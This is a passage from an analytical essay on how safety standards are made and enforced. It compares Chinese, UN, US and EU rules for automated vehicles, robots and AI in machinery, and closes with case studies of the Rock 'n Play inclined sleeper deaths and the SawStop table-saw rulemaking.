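Like the cobot limits, GB 44721 applies whether or not a trained model is in control. China has begun to address the models directly, but so far only in guidance.

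On 10 November 2026 the automotive committee's subcommittee on connected vehicles published six draft documents on AI in cars and invited comments until 10 December. Two are about end-to-end models, one covering how to develop them and the other how to test them. An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns camera images into driving commands, and there may be no intermediate result for an engineer to check. In an older design, separate programs identify objects, predict how they will move and plan a path, so an engineer can check the result of each step. The remaining four drafts cover information security, data security, risk assessment and governance, and technical requirements for driving systems that use AI.

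All six are guiding technical documents, so a company could ignore them without breaking any rule. For example, the guidance could advise companies to keep some test scenarios out of their training data, to test how a model handles situations it hasn't seen. A company that trained on every scenario would get better test results and could still have its car approved.

The documents may gain some force through the safety case, because an auditor checking whether a company tested its model properly will look for a published method, and these will be the obvious ones. The companies and institutes that write them could then influence approvals even though the documents are not binding.

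Software updates are the hardest part to regulate. Approval under GB 44721 covers the driving software, and a separate mandatory standard governs how makers update it. But Internet Info Agency reported that some carmakers had sent out updates without validating them enough. In August 2026, MIIT, the police ministry and two other agencies began a year-long campaign to check, among other things, whether makers test their automated functions adequately and keep the logs that investigators need.

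### Rules negotiated by governments

Governments wrote two texts on automated driving at WP.29, a United Nations forum for vehicle rules: UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26, adopted in June 2026, and UN Regulation No. 185. The texts belong to different treaties. Countries that apply a UN Regulation approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation has no approval system, so countries can build it into their existing systems. A government that votes for a Global Technical Regulation must consider adopting it but may decide not to.

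Only governments vote, but the carmakers' international federation and other associations attend the meetings and supply much of the technical detail. The process therefore differs from ISO's mainly in who decides. Parliaments can ask their own officials why they agreed to a clause, but they can rarely ask the experts in an ISO working group.

SESEC credits China with leading the work on the global regulation. MIIT says GB 44721 covers all of the regulation's core technical requirements. SESEC says the Chinese text also has clearer limits for Levels 3 and 4 and tests suited to Chinese traffic. A Chinese carmaker that meets the national standard should therefore have less to change when it exports, which gives MIIT a commercial reason to promote the same rules at the UN.

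The UN texts also come with guidance that can be important even though it is non-binding. A November 2026 revision explains what it means for a system to drive in "real time" and says that the system may combine its sensor readings with other information, such as maps. That settles a question for companies whose cars rely on detailed maps. Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States have jointly proposed further work on both regulations, with the final draft amendments due by January 2029.

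### Self-certification in the United States

The United States does not approve cars before they are sold. Under a 1966 federal statute, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can test cars afterwards and order a recall if it finds a violation or an unreasonable risk. The federal standards deal mostly with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and a company can meet them without showing that its software drives well.

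This system tends to act late. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers were paying attention. China's standard will apply similar checks before a new model goes on sale. The American approach lets NHTSA act on dangers that no standard covers, while a Chinese maker with a valid approval can argue that it did everything the rules required. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance, so it learns of some problems without waiting for complaints.

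The closest American counterpart to the Chinese safety-case audit is UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the standards organization UL first published in 2020. A company following it writes a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The standard lists many topics for the company to consider, including how it trained and tested its models. It calls for independent assessment but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. Instead, the company proposes its own level of acceptable risk and argues that the vehicle meets it.

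UL works under ANSI's rules, so the committee that votes on UL 4600 has to balance the interests of makers, users and others. In principle, that is a better safeguard against capture than China had when 19 companies helped to draft GB 47955. But an American carmaker can decline to write a safety case or keep the one it writes private, while a Chinese carmaker that does either with a Level 3 car after July 2027 won't be able to sell it.

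## European standards for AI and machinery

Private standards carry more legal weight in the European Union than in the United States, but they are less binding than China's mandatory standards. EU laws set general requirements, and private bodies write the details in harmonized standards. The committee JTC 21 is writing the standards for AI. For robots, the European bodies mostly adopt ISO standards such as ISO 10218.

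This division of labor dates from 1985. The European Commission described the current procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks a recognized standards body for a standard, sends observers to the committee, and checks the finished text against the law and its own request. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only with that citation. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation. But the Commission is not allowed to rewrite the technical content, so it can only accept or refuse the committee's text.

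In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021, makes some decisions that go beyond engineering. For example, the AI Act requires the risk that remains after a maker has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but leaves much of the meaning of that word to the standards.

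### Counting a committee without a public list

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, tried to reconstruct it in *Bias baked in* (January 2025). Its researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then adding others whom colleagues had named in posts and a few from online profiles for talks and conferences.

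| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| None of these | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which seemed to have sent one person. A few large foreign companies had sent several people. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

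The researchers missed at least 57 experts, since the Commission says more than 200 are registered. If the total is 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on whom they missed. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems doubtful, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, while labor inspectors have little reason to advertise there. The group also campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had an interest in the result. But it explained its method, and several people involved in the process told it that the list looked accurate.

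The evidence about the national committees is better, because some of them publish their membership lists. These committees decide how each country votes in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. The lists overstate how many people do the work. An official on one national committee said about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

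A large company can also join the national committee of every country where it has an office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries expressed much the same opinion. The expert later discovered that they all had the same line manager. The expert is anonymous and nobody can check the story, but some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described the same practice at ISO.

### Two official answers

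The European Commission has given two different accounts of industry's share. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its 2026 reply, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The reply doesn't give the number of respondents, and only participants can open the platform where the results are kept.

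Both accounts could be true if the questionnaire counted some consultants as independents. In Corporate Europe Observatory's own count, 38% worked directly for companies, so whether there was a corporate majority depends on how many of the 24 consultants are counted as corporate. A consultant might work for a hospital or for Microsoft, and consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them.

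The Commission also argues that companies should play a central part because they have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to involve many industry engineers in writing the standards, but a weaker reason to let companies decide how much risk to other people is acceptable, since knowing their products doesn't make them better judges of that.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

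In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, under which the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

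The European Commission replied that the expert-group rules wouldn't work for standards. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. But the Commission could let companies take part and still publish their names, as China's industry ministry did with its humanoid committee.

The Commission's reasons for not naming the members were weaker. In 2025 it cited data protection and copyright, and in 2026 it said someone would first have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. The bodies earn money by selling standards, and it is hard to see how a list of employers would reduce those sales. The Commission also said it didn't have this information, because the members' platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

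CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex to the reply. Under their rules, working documents should not leave the participating organizations, but anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI work, for example through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rule is also narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory made it sound. The group quoted a code of conduct that commits participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of others. The full sentence applies that restriction only when someone uses information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows exceptions with consent. The rule therefore protects people who speak frankly at a meeting, and wouldn't prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a roster.

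Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman's summary of the outcome, reports a finding of no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of their texts before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. The news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), took its headline from these suggestions rather than the finding. The Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestions, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC.

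### Funded seats without votes

A 2012 EU regulation gives four organizations the right to take part in European standards work, and the EU helps pay for their participation. The European Commission's yearly grants cover all their standards work, not just AI.

| Organization | Represents | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
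| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 |

The largest grant goes to a business organization, though its members' interests often differ from Microsoft's. The trade unions receive less than a tenth of the total. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part in meetings and consolidating feedback is a full-time job.

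The four may attend meetings, comment on drafts, argue over wording and lead groups, but only the national delegations can vote on a draft. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group. ETUC has chaired the task group on inclusiveness since it began in January 2023. SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is probably the most influential of these positions.

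Neither the Commission's reply nor Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews identify a clause that ETUC or ANEC changed. Civil society participants said they were improving the texts. Camille Dornier, who had followed the work for the European consumer organization BEUC, said their impact would be clear only after the votes. Outsiders can't trace that impact because the comments and minutes aren't public. The lack of a known example is therefore little evidence that these groups have no influence.

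They have fewer rights at ISO. Dornier pointed out that ISO and the IEC don't automatically admit them, and that taking part there as well would require twice the resources. Yet many European standards start as ISO or IEC texts. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

### A dispute over the meaning of risk

The best-documented change to JTC 21's plans came from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed to use it for the quality management system that the AI Act requires. A Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for the European text.

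JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, objected that 42001 concerns an organization and its processes, while the AI Act concerns products. The two texts also differ on risk, which in 42001 means risk to the organization and in the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the ISO definition could have weighed the danger to a worker against its own lost profit. The Commission ruled that 42001 was unsuitable, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and keep what fitted European law.

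The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. It also shows that an outside authority can correct a text without a vote on the committee. The Commission could do so because the AI Act gave it a definition to compare the standard with. It would have had less to rely on if the dispute had been about how many falls per thousand hours are acceptable for a humanoid robot, since the law gives no figure.

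In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of technical detail. Under the officials' checklist, tests should be reproducible, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should apply to the product, not to the maker's competence or resources. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A review like this can catch a vague standard before it gains legal effect.

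### When a private standard becomes law

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice increased the Commission's responsibility for harmonized standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), concerned crushed stone that a builder had bought for a youth center in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonized standard for such stone. The Court of Justice ruled that it had the authority to do so even though a private body had written the standard, because a harmonized standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

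The Court could therefore settle the meaning of an unclear clause in a harmonized robot standard, but not in an ordinary ISO standard. The Ombudsman also relied on the ruling to argue that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the result, while leaving the technical content to the standards bodies.

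Two nonprofit organizations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonized standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that the Commission had to disclose the standards because people have an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of EU law.

The ruling gives people access to finished standards but not to records of how they were drafted. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect until it cites the final text, and that it must refuse requests for minutes and experts' contributions in order to protect commercial interests. The Court hasn't decided this point. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the ruling took no position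 on minutes or lists of participants. A worker injured by a robot could therefore read the safety clause the robot was supposed to meet, but might never learn who had asked for a weaker clause.

### Late standards and a postponed law

JTC 21 missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025. The first harmonized standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The other standards were still in development.

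The EU responded by postponing the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, cites the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the new dates.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, replacing a 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
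| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts, originally due on 2 August 2027, and equivalent requirements for machinery |

Delays in a standards committee can therefore help companies even if no clause is weakened. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large technology companies were deliberately delaying the work to keep it at ISO. They offered no proof, and the task is hard enough to explain much of the delay. Uncertainty about the rules also hurts companies that want to sell AI products in Europe.

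Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write the detailed requirements itself by adopting common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonized standard. It may do this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, provided no suitable standard is about to appear. The two missed deadlines seem to satisfy the deadline condition, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use the power and might issue guidance instead. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

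The Commission has good reasons to be cautious about writing common specifications. It has far fewer engineers than the companies do, and a poor specification could be worse than a late one. But a credible alternative can make a committee work faster. The ISO committee on cobots knew that the German insurers had set their own limits, while JTC 21 faces no such alternative. The Commission weakened its position by announcing that it wasn't planning to write common specifications.

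### Which learning systems need an independent check

The Machinery Regulation will matter more for most robots than the AI Act. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the makers of most machines, including ordinary robot arms, may assess their own products. For six categories, however, they must always involve an independent organization, called a notified body. Four of the six are older technologies, such as vehicle lifts. The other two concern machine learning:

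- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function
- machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has put the system on the market separately, in which case the check covers only that system and not the rest of the machine

The notified body may examine a sample design, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or check every unit. It does this before the machine goes on sale, but only if the learned system ensures a safety function. If a trained model chooses which parcel to pick up and a conventional controller limits the robot's speed and force, neither category covers the model.

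Most learned policies in today's robots are frozen, meaning the maker trains the model and fixes its parameters before installing it. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and whether a frozen policy counts is unsettled.

A frozen model does not evolve in the ordinary sense of the word, since it no longer changes. Another part of the regulation supports this reading. It requires makers to consider hazards that could arise after sale from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior, which makes little sense for a model that stays the same.

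The argument for including frozen models is that few makers would let a safety system keep learning unsupervised in a customer's factory, so the two categories would cover almost nothing without them. A frozen model can also be just as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, and can have the same gaps in its training data. If a maker retrains a model every month and sends it to every robot, the robots' behavior evolves even though no robot learns by itself. Excluding frozen models fits the wording better, but including them makes more sense as a safety rule.

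| Learned system | Must a notified body assess it? |
|---|---|
| Separately sold person detector that keeps learning in use | Yes |
| The same detector, frozen after training | Yes on the broad reading; on the narrow one, only if no harmonized standard fully covers it |
| Frozen balance policy in a humanoid | Unclear, because it also depends on whether balance is a safety function |
| Grasping policy with a separate, conventional safety controller | No |

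The second row of the table depends on another list in the regulation, which includes devices that detect people. Makers of products on this list may do their own assessment if they follow harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without such standards, they need a notified body. On the narrow reading, a new standard for frozen detectors would remove the requirement for an independent check, which would give makers a good reason to join the committee that writes it. If that standard were weak, products would have to meet only weak requirements, and nobody outside the company would have to examine them before sale.

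The answer to the question about frozen models may also determine whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. Under Article 6(1) of the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and that product requires third-party assessment. A frozen policy that needs no such assessment under the Machinery Regulation might therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the extra requirements for high-risk AI.

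### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The omnibus stopped most of the AI Act from applying directly to machinery. It moved the Machinery Regulation from one section of an annex, where the full high-risk requirements apply, to another, where only a few articles do. The stated reason was to avoid overlap between the two laws. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislature has empowered it to adopt. These acts must reflect the AI Act's provisions, including those on training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

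In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticize the change on behalf of ETUC. They say it followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and leaves workers without AI-specific protection until as late as August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose emergency brake doesn't engage because its AI fails to recognize a person. In their example, nobody can find out why, because the system kept no record.

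Their criticism of the timing is only partly right. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for all products to August 2028, so leaving machinery under the AI Act would not have protected workers any sooner. They also overstate the case when they say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, it will require machines with self-evolving behavior to stay within their defined task and space. Their safety systems will also have to record data about their decisions, and makers must keep that data for a year. But if a frozen model doesn't count as self-evolving, these requirements may not cover the forklift in their example.

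They have a stronger case about the content. Nobody yet knows how completely the delegated acts will reproduce the AI Act's safeguards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe, also says the real effect will depend on what these acts contain. According to the report, makers benefit because in principle they won't need separate assessments of the same component under two laws.

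The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfills a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, the maker determines this purpose, and AI meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance doesn't qualify. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, which the preamble can't override. A humanoid's balance policy should therefore qualify if its failure could drop a 66 kg robot on someone, even though the maker might say the policy is only meant to make the robot walk. It would count as high-risk only if it also needed third-party assessment.

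To be sure of meeting the 2028 deadline, the Commission has to adopt the delegated acts by about the start of April that year. The amending text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives Parliament and the Council two months to object to a delegated act, and they can extend this by another two. Standards written specifically for AI in machinery may take longer.

Until those standards exist, makers may use the standards from JTC 21. Machines that follow them will be presumed to conform to the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation, including requirements the Commission has yet to add. JTC 21 is writing for every kind of high-risk AI, from hiring software to medical devices, so its standards are unlikely to specify how quickly a forklift must detect a person or how often a humanoid may fall.

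## Inclined sleepers and table saws

Humanoid standards are too new to judge by the injuries they prevent, but standards for two American household products have a longer record. An engineer from the maker of the inclined sleeper, a sloped bed for babies, led the committee that wrote its standard, and dozens of babies died in the product. Table saw makers resisted a device that saves fingers, and the device's main advocate owned the patents on it.

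### Why the regulator waits for the committee

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods in the United States but doesn't approve them before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if following that standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and makers are likely to substantially comply. To justify a mandatory rule, the CPSC must show that one of these conditions fails. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome rule would be adequate.

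Relying on a voluntary standard saves public money when the standard is good. But evidence that a standard is inadequate comes mostly from injuries, which can take years to accumulate.

A separate 2008 law requires the CPSC to set mandatory standards for cribs and other durable infant products. These must still be substantially the same as the voluntary standards, or stricter if that would further reduce injuries.

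### Thirty degrees

Fisher-Price, owned by the toymaker Mattel, launched the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in October 2009. It held a baby at a 30-degree angle, and the company advertised it for sleeping all night. Other infant beds were flat or sloped by less than 10 degrees. American pediatricians had recommended since 2005 that babies sleep on their backs on a firm crib mattress.

The most detailed account is the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report for the committee's Democratic chair, drawn from company documents and interviews. Fisher-Price's internal safety panel warned three times before the launch that someone needed to look into how babies would be positioned. The company consulted one doctor, who was not a pediatrician, and had 62 babies try the sleeper at home. If a bed killed one baby in a thousand, there would be a 94%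 chance of no deaths in a trial of that size. Kitty Pilarz, the company's head of product safety, told investigators that typically "you don't see research saying things are safe."

In 2010 the CPSC proposed limiting the slope of infant beds to five degrees, which would have ruled out the Rock 'n Play. Fisher-Price objected that the limit would ban products that didn't pose the risks it was meant to address. The CPSC then exempted inclined sleepers and told the company that they belonged in another ASTM standard. Canada's health agency treated the product as a bassinet that broke the existing rules and wouldn't let Fisher-Price market it as a sleeper. The company stopped selling it there in 2011.

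Mike Steinwachs, a Fisher-Price engineer, led the ASTM committee that wrote the new standard. In May 2011 a colleague had forwarded him a report from Britain's Royal College of Midwives, which warned that the product must not serve as a cot because babies must always sleep flat on their backs. The House report doesn't establish whether the committee saw this warning. ASTM's rules let makers hold up to half of a committee's seats, while ANSI's guidelines for safety standards usually set the limit at a third. Consultants and test laboratories that depend on makers for business don't count toward ASTM's limit.

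ASTM published the standard, F3118, in May 2015, more than five years after the launch. ASTM International's *New ASTM Standard Addresses Increased Use of Infant Inclined Sleep Products* lists Steinwachs as the technical contact and says the standard covers the maximum incline, the height of the sides and how well they contain the baby. The maximum incline was 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's.

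ASTM has no written rationale for the 30-degree limit. CPSC officials told the House investigators that people in early discussions had started from the 45-degree limit for car seats and applied a "safety factor". Fisher-Price employees had given much the same explanation in court for the angle of the product itself. But a safety factor makes sense only when the starting point is a known limit for the same use. An engineer can divide the load that breaks a beam by 1.5 and be fairly confident that the beam will hold the result. Nobody had found that babies could safely sleep at 45 degrees, and a 2006 study in the *British Medical Journal* had warned of life-threatening breathing problems in babies who slept in car seats.

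The committee therefore seems to have described the existing product in the standard without testing whether the product's central feature was safe. Anyone could check the angle limit with a protractor, but the market leader's product already met it. The cobot limits also rest on debatable judgments, but the committee that set them at least had measurements of when people feel pain.

Other companies then treated the standard as evidence of safety. Dorel, which made a competing sleeper, told the House investigators that it had consulted no doctor or scientist about the design. It relied on ASTM's standards, which it said drew on medical and scientific advice. The 30-degree limit nearly became federal law in April 2017, when the CPSC proposed making the ASTM text mandatory with one change, to the definition of an accessory.

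### Counting the deaths

The number of known deaths rose as more people gained access to the records. The figures below cover only the Rock 'n Play.

| Date of count | Deaths | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 1 | Fisher-Price, told of a death in September 2011 |
| February 2018 | 14 | Fisher-Price, in a report to the CPSC |
| February 2018 | 17 | CPSC staff |
| Early April 2019 | At least 29 | The magazine *Consumer Reports*, from CPSC data |
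| 12 April 2019 | Over 30 | The CPSC, announcing the recall |
| June 2021 | More than 50 | The House staff report |
| January 2023 | About 100 | The CPSC, announcing the recall again |

Some of the babies who died in the sleepers might have died in any bed. About 3,500 American babies die suddenly and unexpectedly each year, and Fisher-Price sold 4.7 million of the sleepers. The company argued that many of the deaths involved extra bedding or existing illness. In April 2018 it presented the CPSC with an analysis by the consultancy Exponent that put the risk of death in the sleepers below that in cribs. Exponent now has two engineers in the humanoid working group.

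The CPSC rejected the comparison, partly because Exponent had estimated the number of cribs from sales. Families hand cribs down and sell them secondhand. If three babies use a crib in turn but the analysis counts it once, the death rate per baby looks three times as high as it really is. (This doesn't show anything about Exponent's work on humanoids, but it does show why a consultant's client matters.)

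The CPSC then paid $248,000 for an independent study that researchers could have done before the Rock 'n Play's launch. The product brought in about that much every two and a half days in 2017. Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, and six colleagues measured babies' muscle activity and oxygen levels in inclined products. They found that a baby who rolled face down had to work its abdominal muscles much harder than on a flat surface, and would tire sooner and could suffocate. They also found some evidence that the incline made rolling over easier. Their September 2019 report concluded that none of the inclined products they tested was safe for sleep.

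The public knew almost nothing about the deaths until 2019. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act stops the CPSC from naming a product without first consulting its maker, and generally from releasing the maker's own reports. When the CPSC warned parents about inclined sleepers in May 2018, it didn't mention Fisher-Price. In early 2019 it accidentally sent *Consumer Reports* data that included product names. The magazine asked for comment at the start of April, and Fisher-Price recalled the product on 12 April. The House report found no sign that either the company or the CPSC had been planning a recall before that.

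Meanwhile, the ASTM committee had been voting on a new warning label about rolling over. In May the CPSC told the committee that "warnings alone are insufficient", and the committee set the revision aside to consider larger changes, according to ASTM International (2019). That autumn, the CPSC's *Supplemental Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Infant Sleep Products* (2019) proposed limiting the incline to 10 degrees. The commissioners approved a final rule in June 2021, days before the House committee published its report and held a hearing.

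Congress banned inclined sleepers in May 2022 and gave makers 180 days to comply, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022). ASTM withdrew its standard the same year. The ban took effect in November 2022, 13 years after the launch.

### How a saw detects a finger

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. The CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that 26,500 people needed emergency treatment for blade injuries in 2017, and that about 2,800 of them had an amputation. The yearly estimates for 2010 to 2021 add up to about 367,000 injuries.

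In the 1990s Stephen Gass, who founded SawStop, invented a way to prevent most serious table saw injuries. His saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but a finger changes it because the human body stores electric charge. When the signal changes, a brake stops the blade, and the blade's momentum pulls it below the table.

In the CPSC's proposed test, a probe that imitates a finger moves toward the blade at 1 m/s, and the cut must be no deeper than 3.5 mm. UL had put the line between simple and complicated finger wounds at 4 mm, and the CPSC subtracted half a millimeter for the outer skin, which the probe lacks. At that speed a finger travels 3.5 mm in 3.5 milliseconds, so the saw has roughly that long to react. A blade spinning at 4,000 revolutions a minute completes less than a quarter of a turn in that time.

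CPSC staff ran 11 tests each on a SawStop and a Bosch saw, and the deepest cut was 2.8 mm. SawStop also reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. If those records are complete, the rule of three puts the rate of severe injury below about one in 2,300 activations. But SawStop compiled the records and had a strong interest in the result.

### The votes at UL

Gass first tried to license the invention to the large saw makers for about 8% of the wholesale price. When the talks failed, he asked UL in December 2002 to require such a device on every table saw. UL referred the proposal to its panel on table saws, which turned it down.

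Instead, UL adopted a better blade guard, which every new saw had to have from 2010. The guard comes off for certain cuts, and people often leave it off. The Power Tool Institute, the makers' trade association, studied 299 accidents, about a third of them on saws with the new guard. In more than half of the accidents on those saws, the user had removed the guard.

The CPSC has conflicting data on the new guard. Its 2017 survey suggested that the risk of injury was seven times as high with old guards as with new ones. If that were true, injuries would have fallen by about 43% once half the saws in use had the new guard, other things being equal. Yet estimated injuries stayed near 30,000 a year, even after saws with the new guard became the majority. The yearly estimates have a margin of error of about 20%, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but hardly one of that size. I think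 the CPSC was right to conclude that the voluntary standard hadn't solved the problem.

UL tried again in 2015 and 2016 with proposals for a maximum cut of 4 mm. CPSC staff supported both proposals, but neither passed. UL itself thought the technology would reduce injuries, so in 2017 it published the test procedure as a recommended practice. A standards body can therefore want a stricter rule and fail to get it past its own panel.

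SawStop sued the makers, claiming they controlled the panel through employees and friendly consultants and had agreed to vote as a bloc. The Fourth Circuit dismissed that part of the case in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015) because the alleged facts showed only "ordinary participation in lawful standard-setting processes". Companies may vote in their own interest, and voting that way generally raises an antitrust problem only if someone corrupts the procedure, for example by packing a panel with paid supporters. The judges also noted that UL's decision hadn't kept SawStop's saws off the market.

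They did allow SawStop to pursue a separate claim that the makers had jointly agreed not to license the device. SawStop alleged that the makers feared liability, because if one large company adopted the device, injured customers could sue the others for leaving it out. In *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018), the Fourth Circuit ended that claim because SawStop had filed too late, so no court decided whether such an agreement existed. The fear of lawsuits was reasonable. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to a man who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw without flesh detection, and an appeals court upheld the award.

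### Cost, false triggers and patents

The makers also had better arguments. The CPSC expected the price of the cheapest saws to rise from about $129 to $400 or more. An 8% royalty on a $400 saw would come to $32 at most, so most of the increase would pay for engineering and parts. Some buyers might keep an old saw or use a more dangerous tool instead. Even so, the CPSC estimated that the rule would save between $1.28 billion and $2.32 billion a year after costs, mostly by preventing injuries.

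False triggers are harder to assess. Very wet wood or a hidden nail can set off the brake, and the owner then has to replace the brake cartridge and often the blade. Commenters predicted that some people would switch the system off to avoid this. The CPSC replied that the device shouldn't interfere with normal use, but gave no false-trigger rate.

Patents were the most serious objection. SawStop and its associates had petitioned the CPSC in 2003 to require the kind of device they had patented. When Bosch brought out a rival saw that used a small explosive charge to fire the blade downward, SawStop complained to a federal trade agency, which banned imports of the Bosch saw in January 2017 for infringing two patents. CPSC staff had tested that saw and found it about as good as SawStop's. The rule would have protected fingers, but it might also have forced every other maker to buy from SawStop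 or leave the market.

The CPSC answered that it was setting a maximum depth of cut, not prescribing a technology, and it proposed giving makers three years to comply. Setting a performance limit is normally the right way to write a standard, but it helps less if patents block most of the known ways to meet it. In 2023 the main alternative to SawStop's system came from Felder, which used electromagnets to pull the blade down and offered the system only on a saw costing more than $25,000. Commissioner Peter Feldman wrote in his dissent that SawStop held more than 100 related patents and that the agency didn't know the status of most of them. He said the agency risked creating a monopoly "because it shrugged its shoulders at the possibility."

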